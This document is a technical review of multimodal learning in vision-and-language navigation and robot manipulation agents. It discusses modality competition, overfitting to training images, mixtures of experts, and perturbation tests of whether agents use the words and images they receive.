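Suppose that, for both images and sound, the loss starts at 2.0 in training and 2.2 on new clips. For images, these losses fall to 1.2 and 1.6, so O grows by 0.2, G improves by 0.6 and the ratio is 0.33. For sound, they fall to 1.0 and 2.0, so O grows by 0.8, G improves by 0.2 and the ratio is 4. Sound has the lower training loss, but most of what the network learned from it does not help on new clips. The proposed remedy gives each input its own loss, weighted by ΔG / (ΔO)². In this example, images would receive 48 times the weight of sound. On the real clips, the method raised the accuracy of the network with images and sound from 71.7% to 75.8%.

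R2R agents overfit to images far more than to route structure. Stopping training early enough to limit overfitting to images may therefore stop it before the agent has learned the route structure well, and training longer to learn that structure may make the agent overfit to the images.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, emphasise learning speed more. They hypothesise that a network comes to rely on the input it learns from fastest and then stops learning to use the rest. To measure reliance, they replaced the information from one input with its average over the training set and recorded the relative loss of accuracy. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, removing depth in this way lowered the colour branch's accuracy by 63%, while removing colour lowered the depth branch's accuracy by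 1%.

In their most extreme case, each example was a pair of pictures of a handwritten digit, one grey and one coloured. Colour predicted the digit almost perfectly in the training examples but hardly at all in new ones. A network that saw only the grey pictures reached 99.1% accuracy on new examples, while a network that saw both reached 45.3%. When the researchers gave extra training steps to whichever input the network was learning more slowly, accuracy recovered to 91.0%. As in the staircase example, an easily learned detail of appearance helped in training but not afterwards. Because the colour was both quick to learn and of little use on new examples, this experiment can't separate the effects of competition from those of overfitting.

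A combined network that neglects one of its inputs can still outperform the best single-input network. On the gesture data, the combined network hardly used colour but scored 79.8%, compared with 77.6% for the best single-input network.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that competition can occur in a simplified network. Each of two inputs has its own encoder, the network adds their outputs, and each input is enough to classify most examples but not all. Let Γ measure how well an encoder has picked up the signal for one category. Early in training it grows roughly as

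Γ_(t+1) ≈ Γ_t + η c Γ_t^(q−1), with q at least 3

where η is the learning rate and c reflects the strength of the signal. Growth depends on a power of Γ, so a small lead widens. If q is 3, c is the same for both inputs and they start at 0.11 and 0.10, the leader reaches 10 when the other has only reached about 1. By then the leader alone explains most of the training examples, and little error remains to drive the other encoder. The start is random, so even an input with a much weaker signal sometimes wins.

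The proof puts the whole network's error on new examples at about p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where μ is the share of examples for which an input is insufficient and p is the probability that the input wins. With μ₁ = 10%, μ₂ = 30%, p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.3, the combined network makes errors on 16% of examples, compared with 10% for a network given only the better input. The combined network loses the advantage of having two inputs because it relies on just one of them for each category. Navigation agents are more complicated, with attention, memory and a fixed image network, so the proof shows that the effect is possible but not that it occurs in them.

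Measurements on trained networks support the idea. In a task with sound and images, *AIM* (2025) found that sound, the stronger input, was about as accurate after joint training as when trained alone, while images became much less accurate. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) found that even the stronger input scored slightly lower than when trained alone. In object detection, *SiMO* (2026) reports that a model trained with a camera and a laser scanner did worse than one trained with the scanner alone. It suggests that the scanner dominates because it gives 3D positions directly, while a network has to infer them from photographs. However, *G2D* (2025) found that the imbalance between inputs depended on the dataset.

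### Weighing competition against overfitting in navigation

In Hu and colleagues' version of this idea, words such as "left" match the route structure easily, whereas ResNet features are closer to raw pixels and need more data. An agent trained on both may then learn to rely mostly on the route structure. This could explain why images would make no difference in new buildings, as with Self-Monitoring, but not why they would lower success, because an agent that ignored its images would score the same as a non-visual one. It also conflicts with the results in seen buildings, where images raised success by more than 20 points with student forcing, so those agents relied on them heavily.

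Competition in the opposite direction fits better. If an agent memorises the training routes by sight faster than it learns how the words fit the geometry, little error remains to train its use of the geometry. In a new building, the remembered views are useless, and the agent understands the route structure less well than a non-visual agent does. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes the general case, in which the input a network learns first may not be the one that contributes most, so the network can overfit it.

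Competition would then add to the damage from overfitting, not replace it as an explanation. As the bookcase example shows, overfitting alone can lower success even if the agent has learned the directional part perfectly. The experiments with more buildings also support overfitting as an explanation, since they varied the number of buildings while holding the amount of data constant. The results with category features are more ambiguous, because categories are both harder to memorise as appearance and easier to match with words. But success in seen buildings fell for all three agents that used predicted segmentation, and making images easier to learn does not explain that fall.

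A natural test would be to slow learning from the input that an agent learns faster and see whether success in new buildings improves. Several methods do something similar. *MILES* (2025), for example, lowers the learning rate for the dominant input. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2026) compared four families of these methods on recognising a speaker's sentiment from words, face and voice. None reliably beat plain joint training, and with face and voice alone on the smaller dataset, all scored 1.2 to 7.6 points lower.

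Kaffeza and colleagues argue that such methods wrongly treat speed of learning as a measure of usefulness, and they built two artificial tasks to show it. In one, the quickly learned input remained informative on new examples. In the other, it predicted the answer perfectly in training but not on new examples, much like the look of a training building. One method, called OGM-GE, strongly suppressed the fast input in both tasks. This lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 97.4% in the first task. In the second, suppression was the right response, but accuracy stayed at 10.1%. So if rebalancing did not improve an R2R agent, its inputs could still be competing, and if it did, the improvement would not show whether the fast input had kept the agent from learning the other or had only misled it.

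A better test would measure what a jointly trained agent has learned about the route structure. Researchers could freeze the agent, replace its image information with the training average, and train only a new output layer to choose moves. They could then compare it with an agent trained without images from the start. If competition had weakened the jointly trained agent's use of the route structure, it would do worse than the non-visual agent even in seen buildings. If overfitting were the whole explanation, it would do about as well as the non-visual agent, and it would do worse in new buildings only when its images were restored.

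A second test would be to strengthen regularisation, the penalties that discourage a network from fitting its training examples too closely. This should help an agent that only overfits. But Wu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on the size of the weights made a network that classified objects from two views rely more on one of them. If a stronger penalty made a navigation agent rely more on one input without improving it in new buildings, that would suggest competition.

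## Separate experts for each input

With images, the Self-Monitoring agent succeeded in 40.5% of R2R episodes in unseen buildings, and without them it succeeded in 39.7%. The visual and non-visual agents may have solved mostly the same episodes or quite different ones. If the non-visual agent solved only episodes that the visual agent also solved, together they solved 40.5%. If they had no successes in common, they solved 80.2%. If their successes were independent, they solved about 64% (1 − 0.595 × 0.603).

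Hu and colleagues found that the visual agent often succeeded on instructions where the non-visual agent failed, though they do not report how much the two agents' successes overlapped. They therefore combined agents with different visual inputs into what they called a mixture of experts. Their best mixture succeeded in 51.9% of unseen episodes, 11.4 percentage points more than the visual Self-Monitoring agent. Part of this gain comes from averaging several agents, which tends to help whatever inputs they receive.

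### Averaging the scores

In the simplest version, Hu and colleagues trained each expert separately. One expert received image features, one received object labels, and one received neither. All three also had the directions and the route structure, so they differed only in what they could see. At test time the mixture works like this:

1. Place all the experts at the starting viewpoint with the same directions.
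2. Let each expert score every open move, and the stop action, from its own hidden state.
3. Average the experts' scores for each move.
4. Take the move with the highest average, and give it to every expert as the previous action.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the stop action has the highest average.

The scores, known as logits, are the values y_j that an agent converts into probabilities. An expert's score for a move equals the logarithm of the move's probability plus a constant that is the same for all its moves. These constants cancel when the mixture converts the averages into probabilities, so for K experts

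p_j = (Π_k p_j^(k))^(1/K) / Σ_i (Π_k p_i^(k))^(1/K)

where p_j^(k) is the probability that expert k gives to move j. Averaging logits is therefore the same as taking the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one.

Suppose one expert gives three moves the probabilities (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and another gives (0.10, 0.42, 0.48). The geometric means are about 0.22, 0.41 and 0.22, which rescale to (0.26, 0.48, 0.26). The mixture chooses the second move, although neither expert ranked it first.

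An ordinary average of the probabilities would make the same choice here, but the two methods can disagree. If the experts give three moves probabilities of (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.30, 0.68), the first move has the highest ordinary average and the second has the highest geometric mean. Under the geometric mean, one expert can nearly rule out a move by giving it a probability close to zero. Hu and colleagues found in early experiments that averaging logits worked slightly better than averaging probabilities.

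The range from 40.5% to 80.2% describes a system that picks the right agent for each episode and uses only that agent throughout. It doesn't limit what the mixture can score, because the mixture can make choices that neither expert would make. The mixture may therefore succeed where both experts fail alone, or fail where one would have succeeded.

In the earlier white staircase example, averaging can correct a visual mistake. The non-visual agent gave the left exit a score of 2 and the exit straight ahead a score of 0. The visual agent, misled by a dark bookcase, gave them 2 and 3. The averages are 2 and 1.5, so the mixture correctly goes left. If the bookcase had added 5 instead of 3 to the visual agent's score for the exit straight ahead, the averages would be 2 and 2.5, and the mixture would go the wrong way.

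A classical mixture of experts includes another network, called a gate or router, that learns to weight each expert according to the input. It could learn to give the non-visual expert more weight in unfamiliar surroundings. Hu and colleagues instead gave every expert the same fixed weight. An uncertain expert still has less influence, because it gives all the moves similar scores, but an expert that has memorised the training buildings may give a wrong move a high score.

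Trained models do not necessarily learn good weights either. Xie and Alanwar compared several with an ideal observer, which weights each source of information by its reliability. When image and text conflicted, the models gave a source more weight as it became more reliable, but the change was only 11% to 82% as large as the ideal observer's.

### Mixed pairs and pairs of like agents

Two agents trained from different random starting values make partly different mistakes, even if they receive the same inputs. To measure how much this helps, Hu and colleagues also tested pairs of like agents. Success rates in unseen buildings, in per cent, were:

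| Design and visual input | One visual, one non-visual | Two visual | Two non-visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower, image features | 39.5 | 32.1 | 35.1 |
| Speaker-Follower, object labels | 38.4 | 35.4 | 35.1 |
| Speaker-Follower, both | 43.1 | 43.3 | 35.1 |
| Self-Monitoring, image features | 46.9 | 43.5 | 41.0 |
| Self-Monitoring, object labels | 43.4 | 45.2 | 41.0 |
| Self-Monitoring, both | 46.4 | 42.2 | 41.0 |

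The first row gives the clearest evidence that the agents' errors were complementary. The non-visual Speaker-Follower agent scored 35.2% alone, and adding a second non-visual agent made no difference. Adding the visual agent instead raised the score to 39.5%, even though that agent scored only 29.0% alone.

For Self-Monitoring with image features, the mixed pair scored 6.4 points more than the visual agent alone. A second visual agent would have added 3.0 of those points, so nearly half of the gain comes from ordinary ensembling. The other 3.4 points are a little over two standard errors by the rough calculation used earlier.

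Hu and colleagues point out that this mixed pair, the best of all the pairs, beat a pair of visual agents with image features and a pair of non-visual agents. But a pair of agents with object labels scored 45.2%, higher than either of those controls, and the mixed pair beat it by 1.7 points, or about one standard error.

In four of the six rows, the mixed pair beat both of its controls by 3.0 to 4.4 points. With both kinds of visual input, the Speaker-Follower mixture tied with two agents of the same kind. With object labels, the Self-Monitoring mixture scored 1.8 points less than two agents of the same kind. A non-visual partner was therefore usually more useful than a second copy of the visual agent.

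### Three experts and joint training

Combining three Self-Monitoring agents, one with image features, one with object labels and one with no visual input, raised the success rate to 49.5%, 2.6 percentage points above the best pair. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that image features and object labels complement each other. However, they did not test three agents of the same kind, so adding any third agent might have helped as much.

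A rough estimate suggests that it would not. If the agents' random errors are independent, averaging K agents leaves 1/K of the error variance, so the second agent removes half of the original variance and the third removes another sixth. A second visual agent added 3.0 points with image features and 3.6 with object labels, so a third agent might add about one more point. Three agents with object labels would then score about 46%, still below 49.5%. This estimate assumes that success rates rise in proportion to the drop in error variance, which may not hold.

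Hu and colleagues also trained the experts jointly. One encoder read the directions for all of them, and each expert had its own decoder. The loss at each step was

loss = −Σ_k log p^(k)(a*)

so every decoder had to give the correct move, a*, a high probability by itself. At test time they averaged the decoders' scores as before. Joint training raised success from 46.9% to 48.3% for the visual and non-visual pair, and from 49.5% to 51.9% for all three experts.

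The separate losses may explain some of this success. They prevent the competition between inputs described earlier, because the non-visual decoder has to learn the route structure however well the visual decoder performs. But separately trained agents also have separate losses, so these can't explain why joint training did better. The shared encoder might, since it has to represent the directions in a way that suits all three decoders. Hu and colleagues did not jointly train decoders with identical inputs, which would have tested this.

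Their main argument rests on a comparison with a single Self-Monitoring agent that received both image features and object labels. This agent had the same information as the three experts combined but succeeded in only 39.5% of episodes, 12.4 percentage points below the combined experts. They conclude that a single model has difficulty learning to ground language in several inputs, and that separate experts encourage the model to use each input.

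Besides dividing the inputs, the mixture has three decoders and averages their predictions, while the single agent has one decoder and makes one prediction. Two copies of the single agent scored 42.2%, so averaging alone accounts for some of the difference. A fairer control would have three jointly trained decoders that all receive both kinds of visual input.

A single agent can also sometimes benefit from several inputs. The Speaker-Follower agent with both kinds of visual input scored 39.8%, about the same as the mixture of the image-feature agent and the non-visual agent.

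A higher success rate also does not show that any of the experts connects words with objects. The expert with object labels might recognise a bedroom from its bed and stop there, whether or not the directions mention a bedroom, because many training routes ended in bedrooms. Its predictions would then raise the mixture's success rate even though it had not grounded the word "bed".

Hu and colleagues report that the jointly trained mixture, which improved results in new buildings, still did about as well in seen buildings as the original Self-Monitoring agent.

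### Choosing experts by the agent's state

*SAME* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2024) brought a learned router to navigation for a different purpose, which was to have one agent handle seven navigation tasks, from following step-by-step directions to finding any object of a named type. Training on several tasks at once can lower performance on some of them. In one experiment, an agent trained only on REVERIE, where the instruction describes a distant object, succeeded in 41% of unseen episodes. When training also included R2R and an object-search task, success on REVERIE fell to 34%. Success on R2R was 65%, compared with 67% for training on R2R alone.

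In *SAME*, the experts are alternative versions of the agent's layer that prepares the views for comparison with the words. At each step, the router takes the average of the view features and a summary of the instruction, computes a probability for each expert and activates the highest-ranked ones. An extra loss penalises uneven use of the experts. Every expert processes both images and language, so none is designed to specialise in either.

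Zhou and colleagues compared several kinds of router on three of the tasks. Success rates in per cent, from single training runs, were:

| What the router receives | R2R | REVERIE | Object search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experts or router | 73.1 | 40.4 | 72.3 |
| The name of the task | 72.8 | 43.7 | 71.1 |
| The instruction | 74.7 | 45.5 | 71.3 |
| The instruction and the views | 73.7 | 45.7 | 71.4 |

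The experts raised success on REVERIE by up to 5.3 points but hardly changed it on the other tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the experts help on REVERIE because an agent there has to alternate between exploring and following the instruction closely. If so, the router may need to switch experts along the route, which it can't do if it receives only the task's name or the instruction.

The table gives little support for that explanation. Giving the router the views as well as the instruction raised REVERIE success by only 0.2 points, though the agents took more direct routes, raising their score on a measure that penalises detours from 36.6 to 38.0. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing experts according to the instruction, which stays the same throughout an episode.

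### One expert per sensor in robot arms

Research on robot arms has since come closer to Hu and colleagues' original idea. Many of the systems in this research use diffusion policies, which start with a random sequence of movements and refine it in steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise that remains in the sequence. A robot can combine two policies that use different sensors by averaging their noise estimates, much as the navigation mixture averages scores.

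Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Composable Diffusion Policy via Inference-Time Distribution-level Composition*, combined a policy that received images with one that received point clouds, which are sets of measured 3D positions. They trained the policies separately and tried nine fixed weightings on simulated two-armed tasks. Success rates in per cent were:

| Task | Images | Point cloud | Equal weights | Best of nine weightings |
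|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place an empty cup | 42 | 62 | 84 | 86 |
| Place a shoe | 37 | 36 | 60 | 60 |
| Pick up two bottles (easy) | 77 | 36 | 82 | 85 |
| Pick up two bottles (hard) | 49 | 64 | 64 | 71 |
| Place two shoes | 8 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| Pick an apple out of clutter | 5 | 26 | 13 | 25 |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 0 | 76 | 12 | 61 |

The combination often beat both policies by a wide margin when both were reasonably good, but it did much worse than the better policy when the other was useless. The image policy never succeeded at the hammer task, and giving it half the weight cut success from 76% to 12%. Even a weight of 0.1 lowered success by 15 points. Equal weights worked for Hu and colleagues' navigation agents, perhaps because none of them was that much worse than the others.

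Cao and colleagues chose the best weighting after seeing the results, so the results in the last column look better than they should. They also ran no controls that combined two image policies or two point-cloud policies, so an unknown share of their gains comes from ordinary ensembling.

A learned router might avoid the hammer problem by giving the useless policy almost no weight. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Manipulation via Multi-Modal Policy Consensus*, trained one expert for each kind of sensor and a router to weight them. The combined policy is a weighted product,

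p(a | m) ∝ Π_i p_i(a | m_i)^(w_i)

where m_i is the reading from sensor i and w_i is its weight. With equal weights, this is the same geometric mean that Hu and colleagues used.

On four simulated tasks, the mixture with learned weights succeeded in 66% of trials. The same mixture with equal weights succeeded in 61%, a single policy that received all the inputs joined in 56%, and the best policy with only one input in 54%. Half of the mixture's 10-point gain over the single policy therefore didn't depend on learning the weights. With 200 test configurations, the standard error of a difference is about 5 points, so the experiment is too small to show reliably what learning the weights added.

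Chen and colleagues also ran tests on a real robot with cameras and touch sensors. When it had to pick a marker out of an opaque bag, the mixture succeeded in 65% of trials and a camera-only policy in 35%. A single policy with both inputs did worse than the camera-only policy, succeeding in only 5%. When the robot had to turn a spoon around in its gripper, the mixture succeeded in 75% of trials, the camera-only policy in 67% and the single policy with both inputs in 21%. Chen and colleagues argue that touch matters only during the short part of each task when the robot is in contact with something. A single network may treat such a rare signal as noise.

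The same imbalance can affect the router. *When Does Touch Matter?* (Jiang, Dominguez and Seita, 2026) tested Chen and colleagues' method on a robot hand that had to grasp a particular object among others. The router gave the vision expert about 95% of the weight. That share changed by less than 0.4 percentage points as the hand approached, touched and lifted the object, although touch should have mattered more after contact.

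The mixture succeeded in 15 of 25 trials, compared with 14 for a policy with vision alone and 24 for a single policy that joined all the inputs. The nine-trial difference between the mixture and the single policy is too large to attribute to chance, but Jiang and colleagues designed the single policy and may have tuned it more carefully than the alternatives. The mixture may have done worse because its router learned from all parts of the demonstrations, and vision was the most useful input in most of them. If so, touch was still neglected after the inputs were divided among experts, but by the router instead of the policy.

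Designers can also rank the inputs themselves, for example by putting vision above touch, as in *Factorizing Diffusion Policies for Observation Modality Prioritization* (2025). On several simulated benchmarks with little training data, this policy raised success by 15 points over one that used all the inputs jointly. Designers must know in advance which input deserves priority.

### Experts without the instruction

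When a robot arm ignores its instructions, an expert that receives only images can show what the robot would do without them. Researchers have used such experts both in training, as a starting point or a contrast, and when the robot acts.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* first trains a policy without instructions, then freezes it and adds new parts that receive the instructions. *APT* uses the same two stages, but the second starts from the trained vision policy's parameters. Both rely on the idea that once the policy has learned all it can from images, it can lower its loss further only by using the instruction.

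That holds only if the instruction contains information that the images lack. When each scene has only one task, two stages make the policy hardly more likely to learn the language than one stage does.

*LA4VLA* (2026) reverses the order by first training its policy to act from instructions and measurements of the robot's own position, without images, and adding vision later. A recording of one task may contain thousands of images but only one instruction, so a policy trained on all inputs at once gets much more varied practice with vision than with language. The first stage resembles training a non-visual navigation agent, except that it prepares the policy for later training with images.

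Lian and colleagues use the contrast between two branches of one model during training. One branch chooses actions from the images alone, and the other also receives the instruction. Training favours actions for which

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)]

is large, where π is the policy with the instruction ℓ, and p is the policy with only the images v. The ratio is large when the instruction makes an action much more likely than the scene alone does. Its average over the data would be the conditional mutual information defined earlier, with the instruction in the place of the images.

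In practice, the model computes a related quantity based on how well it can predict the instruction from its internal representation of the action. Lian and colleagues create the image-only branch by placing the instruction after the part of the input that represents the action. The model processes its input in order, so the action part can't use the instruction. Only the full branch runs on the robot, so the image-only branch adds no computation there.

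This training raised average success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%, with 480 trials. Success rose by 13.6 points on putting a carrot on a plate and by 15.0 on putting an eggplant in a basket. Better use of language may plausibly explain these gains, but success on the intended task doesn't show whether the model would follow a different instruction in the same scene.

Fang and colleagues did test that, with a method that needs both policies while the robot is acting. It combines their movements as

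a = a_v + ω (a_vℓ − a_v)

where a_v is the movement chosen from the images alone and a_vℓ is the movement chosen with the instruction. If ω is 1, the robot simply follows the full policy. Fang and colleagues set it to 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, which amounts to giving the full policy a weight of 1.5 and the image-only policy a weight of −0.5. Hu and colleagues average their experts to use what each knows, whereas this method subtracts one expert to remove its influence.

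Suppose the familiar object is on the left and the instruction asks for one on the right. The image-only policy would move the gripper 8 cm to the left. The instruction has some effect on the full policy, which would move it only 2 cm to the left. The difference is 6 cm to the right, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives 9 cm. Adding this to the image-only policy's move results in the gripper moving 1 cm to the right.

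They compared two sources for the image-only movement. One was the original model with a blank instruction, which needs no further training. The other was a model that they trained separately without instructions. When they asked π0.5 for unfamiliar tasks in familiar scenes, the results in per cent were:

| Method | Completed the requested task | Completed the scene's original task |
|---|---|---|
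| Original model | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| Contrast with a blank instruction | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| Contrast with a separate image-only model | 21.7 | 36.2 |

The separate expert worked better, perhaps because a model trained with instructions responds unpredictably to a blank instruction. A single model trained to play both roles, with instructions removed at random, had a success rate of only 3.7% on one group of tasks, compared with 24.4% for the original model. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the missing instructions, which weakened the model's response to language.

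On a real robot, the version with a separate expert raised success by an average of 17.2 points. It nearly doubled memory use, from 8.5 to 16.5 gigabytes, and increased the time to compute each sequence of 15 steps from 80 to 133 milliseconds. Larger values of ω further reduced the influence of the familiar task, but eventually made the movements less accurate.

The method also works only if the full policy responds at least slightly to the instruction. If the two policies choose the same movement, their difference is zero, and no value of ω changes what the robot does. OpenVLA-OFT, which relied most heavily on the scene, completed the requested task in 0.4% of trials without the method and 2.1% with it, even though Fang and colleagues raised ω to 3.

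## Testing whether trained agents use what they see and read

Training a new agent without an input, as in the 2019 experiments, shows how well an agent can do on the benchmark without that input. Researchers test whether an existing agent uses an input by keeping its parameters fixed, altering the input and observing how its behaviour changes.

### Why one experiment cannot replace the other

In the earlier example of "turn left at the couch", an agent trained without images can succeed if there is only one exit on the left. An agent trained with images may still rely on sight, even though the task does not require it. If it has learned to walk towards the couch, blurring its images makes it miss the turn.

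If there are two exits on the left, the task requires sight. But an agent that receives images may still ignore them and always take the sharper turn, in which case blurring the images won't change its choice.

Disturbing an input has other limits. The agent may fail only because the disturbed input is unfamiliar, or succeed because another input carries the same information. If both the photograph and the list of exits show an exit to the left, the agent can lose either one and still turn left, even if it normally uses both.

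Retraining an agent without images can show that its design needs them, but not what it uses them for. If an agent succeeds in 70% of episodes with images and 5% when retrained without them, the full agent may be grounding its instructions in what it sees, for example by finding a couch that the instruction mentions. But the images may instead mainly keep it from walking into obstacles, as they did in R2R-CE.

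### Hiding words and objects

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, altered the inputs of nine trained agents on R2R, Room-Across-Room and Touchdown. They used a program that labels parts of speech to find the nouns in the instructions, and replaced each noun with a blank. Blanking words leaves the agent with less text, so as a control they blanked the same number of words at random. They repeated this for six direction words: left, right, back, front, forward and stop.

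In the indoor images, they painted over objects with the average colour of the surroundings. They also mirrored some of the images, so that a couch on the left appeared on the right. For the four R2R agents, the table gives the change in success in unseen buildings as a percentage of each agent's original rate:

| Change to the input | EnvDrop | FAST | Recurrent VLN-BERT | PREVALENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
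| None (success rate, %) | 49.8 | 63.9 | 53.3 | 57.1 |
| Nouns blanked | −36 | −38 | −21 | −20 |
| As many random words blanked | −31 | −26 | −8 | −8 |
| Direction words blanked | −23 | −23 | −15 | −11 |
| As many random words blanked | −11 | −12 | −4 | −3 |
| All visible objects painted over | −34 | −67 | −37 | −47 |
| Objects named in the directions painted over | −10 | −24 | −5 | −13 |
| As many random objects painted over | −8 | −19 | −3 | −11 |
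| Some images mirrored | −41 | −30 | −48 | −59 |

All four agents used both nouns and direction words. Blanking the nouns lowered their scores by 5 to 13 points more than blanking random words did, and blanking the direction words lowered them by 8 to 12 points more. An R2R instruction has about six nouns and only two direction words, so each direction word mattered roughly three times as much as each noun.

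The agents also used their images. Mirroring the images reduced the agents' successes by 30% to 59%, but it would not have affected an agent that steered only by the bearings of the exits.

The evidence that the agents matched nouns to the right objects is much weaker. Painting over the objects named in the directions lowered scores by only 2 to 5 points more than painting over random ones, and every agent still succeeded in more than 44% of episodes. Zhu and colleagues therefore doubt that the agents reliably connect words with objects. Another explanation is that a kitchen is still recognisable without its sink, so an agent could find the right place from the remaining objects. About 35 objects were visible at each viewpoint, and the directions named about five.

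Agents built as transformers, a newer type of network that relies on attention throughout, did worse when nouns were replaced with random other nouns, such as "football" for "door", than when they were replaced with blanks. The wrong nouns apparently misled these agents, which suggests that the right ones had been guiding them.

Outdoors, the agents hardly used the nouns. On Touchdown, blanking the nouns reduced three agents' successes by 6% to 36%, less than the 15% to 55% reduction from blanking random words. Blanking the direction words reduced successes by 45% to 90%. Schumann and Riezler found the same reliance on direction words on these streets.

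### Agents that ignored left and right

Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*, found agents with the opposite weakness. They compared Recurrent VLN-BERT, which chooses one move at a time, with two agents that rank whole paths. A path-ranking agent compares up to 30 candidate paths with the directions and selects the best match. Success rates in unseen R2R buildings, in per cent, were:

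| Change to the directions | VLN-BERT (ranks paths) | AirBert (ranks paths) | Recurrent VLN-BERT (one move at a time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 66.5 | 62.8 |
| Nouns hidden | 43.7 | 49.9 | 43.9 |
| 13 spatial words hidden | 55.6 | 64.6 | 49.6 |
| "Left" and "right" hidden | 55.6 | 65.8 | 54.7 |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | 56.1 | 66.0 | 46.7 |

Swapping "left" and "right" in the instructions makes correct directions wrong, so an agent that follows them should end up somewhere else. The swap lowered Recurrent VLN-BERT's success rate by 16 points. The path-ranking agents succeeded as often as before, so they must have made little use of the turn directions.

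Hahn and colleagues suggest that an agent that sees the whole path at once can simply match nouns to pictures. If only one of the candidate paths passes a piano, "turn right at the piano" identifies that path whether or not the agent understands "right". The non-visual agents of 2019 had used the turns and ignored the landmarks. R2R therefore lets an agent rely on either the landmarks or the turns alone, depending on what else it receives.

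Hahn and colleagues also removed whole inputs at test time without retraining. VLN-BERT's success fell to 30.2% without the directions and 26.5% without images, which they take as a sign of considerable bias in the dataset. They then trained the same design in three other ways, and these versions succeeded in 18.9%, 21.4% and 14.0% of episodes without images. The benchmark had not changed, so the differences come from how the missing input affected each version. Any of these scores is a valid lower limit on what an agent can achieve without images, but the best achievable score may be far higher.

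The best of the new versions had learned to reject paths whose images were out of order and to fill in missing spatial words. This training made it somewhat more sensitive to direction, but it still succeeded nearly as often with "left" and "right" swapped (57.4% of unseen episodes) as with normal directions (60.6%).

### Four agents built on vision-language models

Many recent agents start from a vision-language model, a large network already trained on images and text, and learn to produce moves. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) tests four such agents on R2R-CE: CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA. Each receives the directions, its current view and a selection of earlier views, then predicts one or more moves.

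To measure how much part of the input matters, Makowski and colleagues had the agent predict its moves twice, once with the normal input and once with that part disturbed. They blurred patches of images, and deleted words or replaced them with their opposites. The intervention score compares where the two sequences of moves would lead:

δ = (1/h) Σ_j [ MSE(x_j, x′_j) + λ · |φ_j − φ′_j| ]

Here h is the number of moves, x_j and φ_j are the agent's position and heading after move j, and x′_j and φ′_j are the same quantities with the disturbed input. MSE is the mean squared difference between the positions, and the difference in heading is the smaller angle between the two headings. The constant λ is the length of one forward step divided by the size of one turn.

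Suppose the agent plans two forward steps of 0.25 metres. With a doorway blurred in its image, it instead turns 15 degrees left and then takes one step. With these step sizes, a 15-degree difference in heading counts as 0.25. After the first move, the difference in position adds 0.03, for a total of 0.28. After the second move, the total is 0.29, so the score is about 0.28. If the blur had not changed the moves, the score would be zero. The score measures only how much the plan changes, so it would be the same if the blur had led the agent to correct a mistake.

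At 200 decision points, the researchers also marked by hand the parts of the image that mattered for the next move. The most influential 1% of pixels lay in the marked regions 66% of the time for CorrectNav, 60% for AwareVLN, 55% for DualVLN and 48% for NaVILA. For the most influential half of the pixels, the figures were 34% to 40%.

If 36% of the most influential half of CorrectNav's pixels lay in marked regions, those regions covered at least 18% of the image on average, so randomly chosen pixels would have scored at least 18%. CorrectNav's 66% is well above chance unless the marked regions were much larger than that, but even its most influential pixels were often in places that a person would consider irrelevant.

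Makowski and colleagues deleted one, three or five words at a time from the directions and compared the most influential words with the phrase a person would need for the next move. At the strictest cut-off, these words were in that phrase 51% of the time for CorrectNav and 34% for NaVILA. The deletions made no difference in 48% of AwareVLN's cases. The researchers think AwareVLN can infer missing words from the surrounding text, so the lack of effect does not prove that it ignored the phrase.

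They also let the agents complete whole episodes while they blurred part of the memory, starting with the oldest images. The current view stayed sharp. Success rates on a subset of the unseen validation episodes, in per cent, were:

| Agent | No blur | 50% of past images blurred | 90% of past images blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0 | 50.0 | 35.8 |
| DualVLN | 48.5 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| AwareVLN | 58.2 | 49.3 | 15.7 |
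| NaVILA | 50.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |

The percentages are consistent with a subset of 134 episodes, for which the standard error of a difference is about 6 points. The losses with half the memory blurred could therefore be due to chance. With 90% of the memory blurred, every agent lost at least 20 points, and AwareVLN lost 42.5.

AwareVLN's large loss is surprising because its intervention scores for memory were fairly low. CorrectNav's moves were more sensitive to the blur, yet its loss over whole episodes was the smallest. The two measurements differ because Makowski and colleagues calculated the intervention score at fixed points on the correct route. In a whole episode, an agent can make a different move and recover, or drift off the route through a series of small errors. A single changed move is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent needs its memory to reach the goal.

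Makowski and colleagues conclude that the agents respond to all their inputs and do not depend on just one. But the agents were about as sensitive to regions that people considered irrelevant as to relevant ones. Makowski and colleagues suggest overfitting, too little variety in the training data or shortcuts as possible reasons, but their experiments cannot show which is responsible. They also did not retrain agents without images or directions, so their results do not show how well agents of these designs could do with only one input.

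### Using images without grounding words

Images from a moving robot are often less clear than those in a simulator. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two existing agents, StreamVLN and JanusVLN, under common disturbances. Changes in lighting or camera height typically lowered their scores by about 10%. StreamVLN's success rate fell from 57.0% to 35.3% with motion blur and to 20.1% with a swaying camera. JanusVLN's success rate, adjusted for detours, fell from 56.8% to 4.2% with motion blur.

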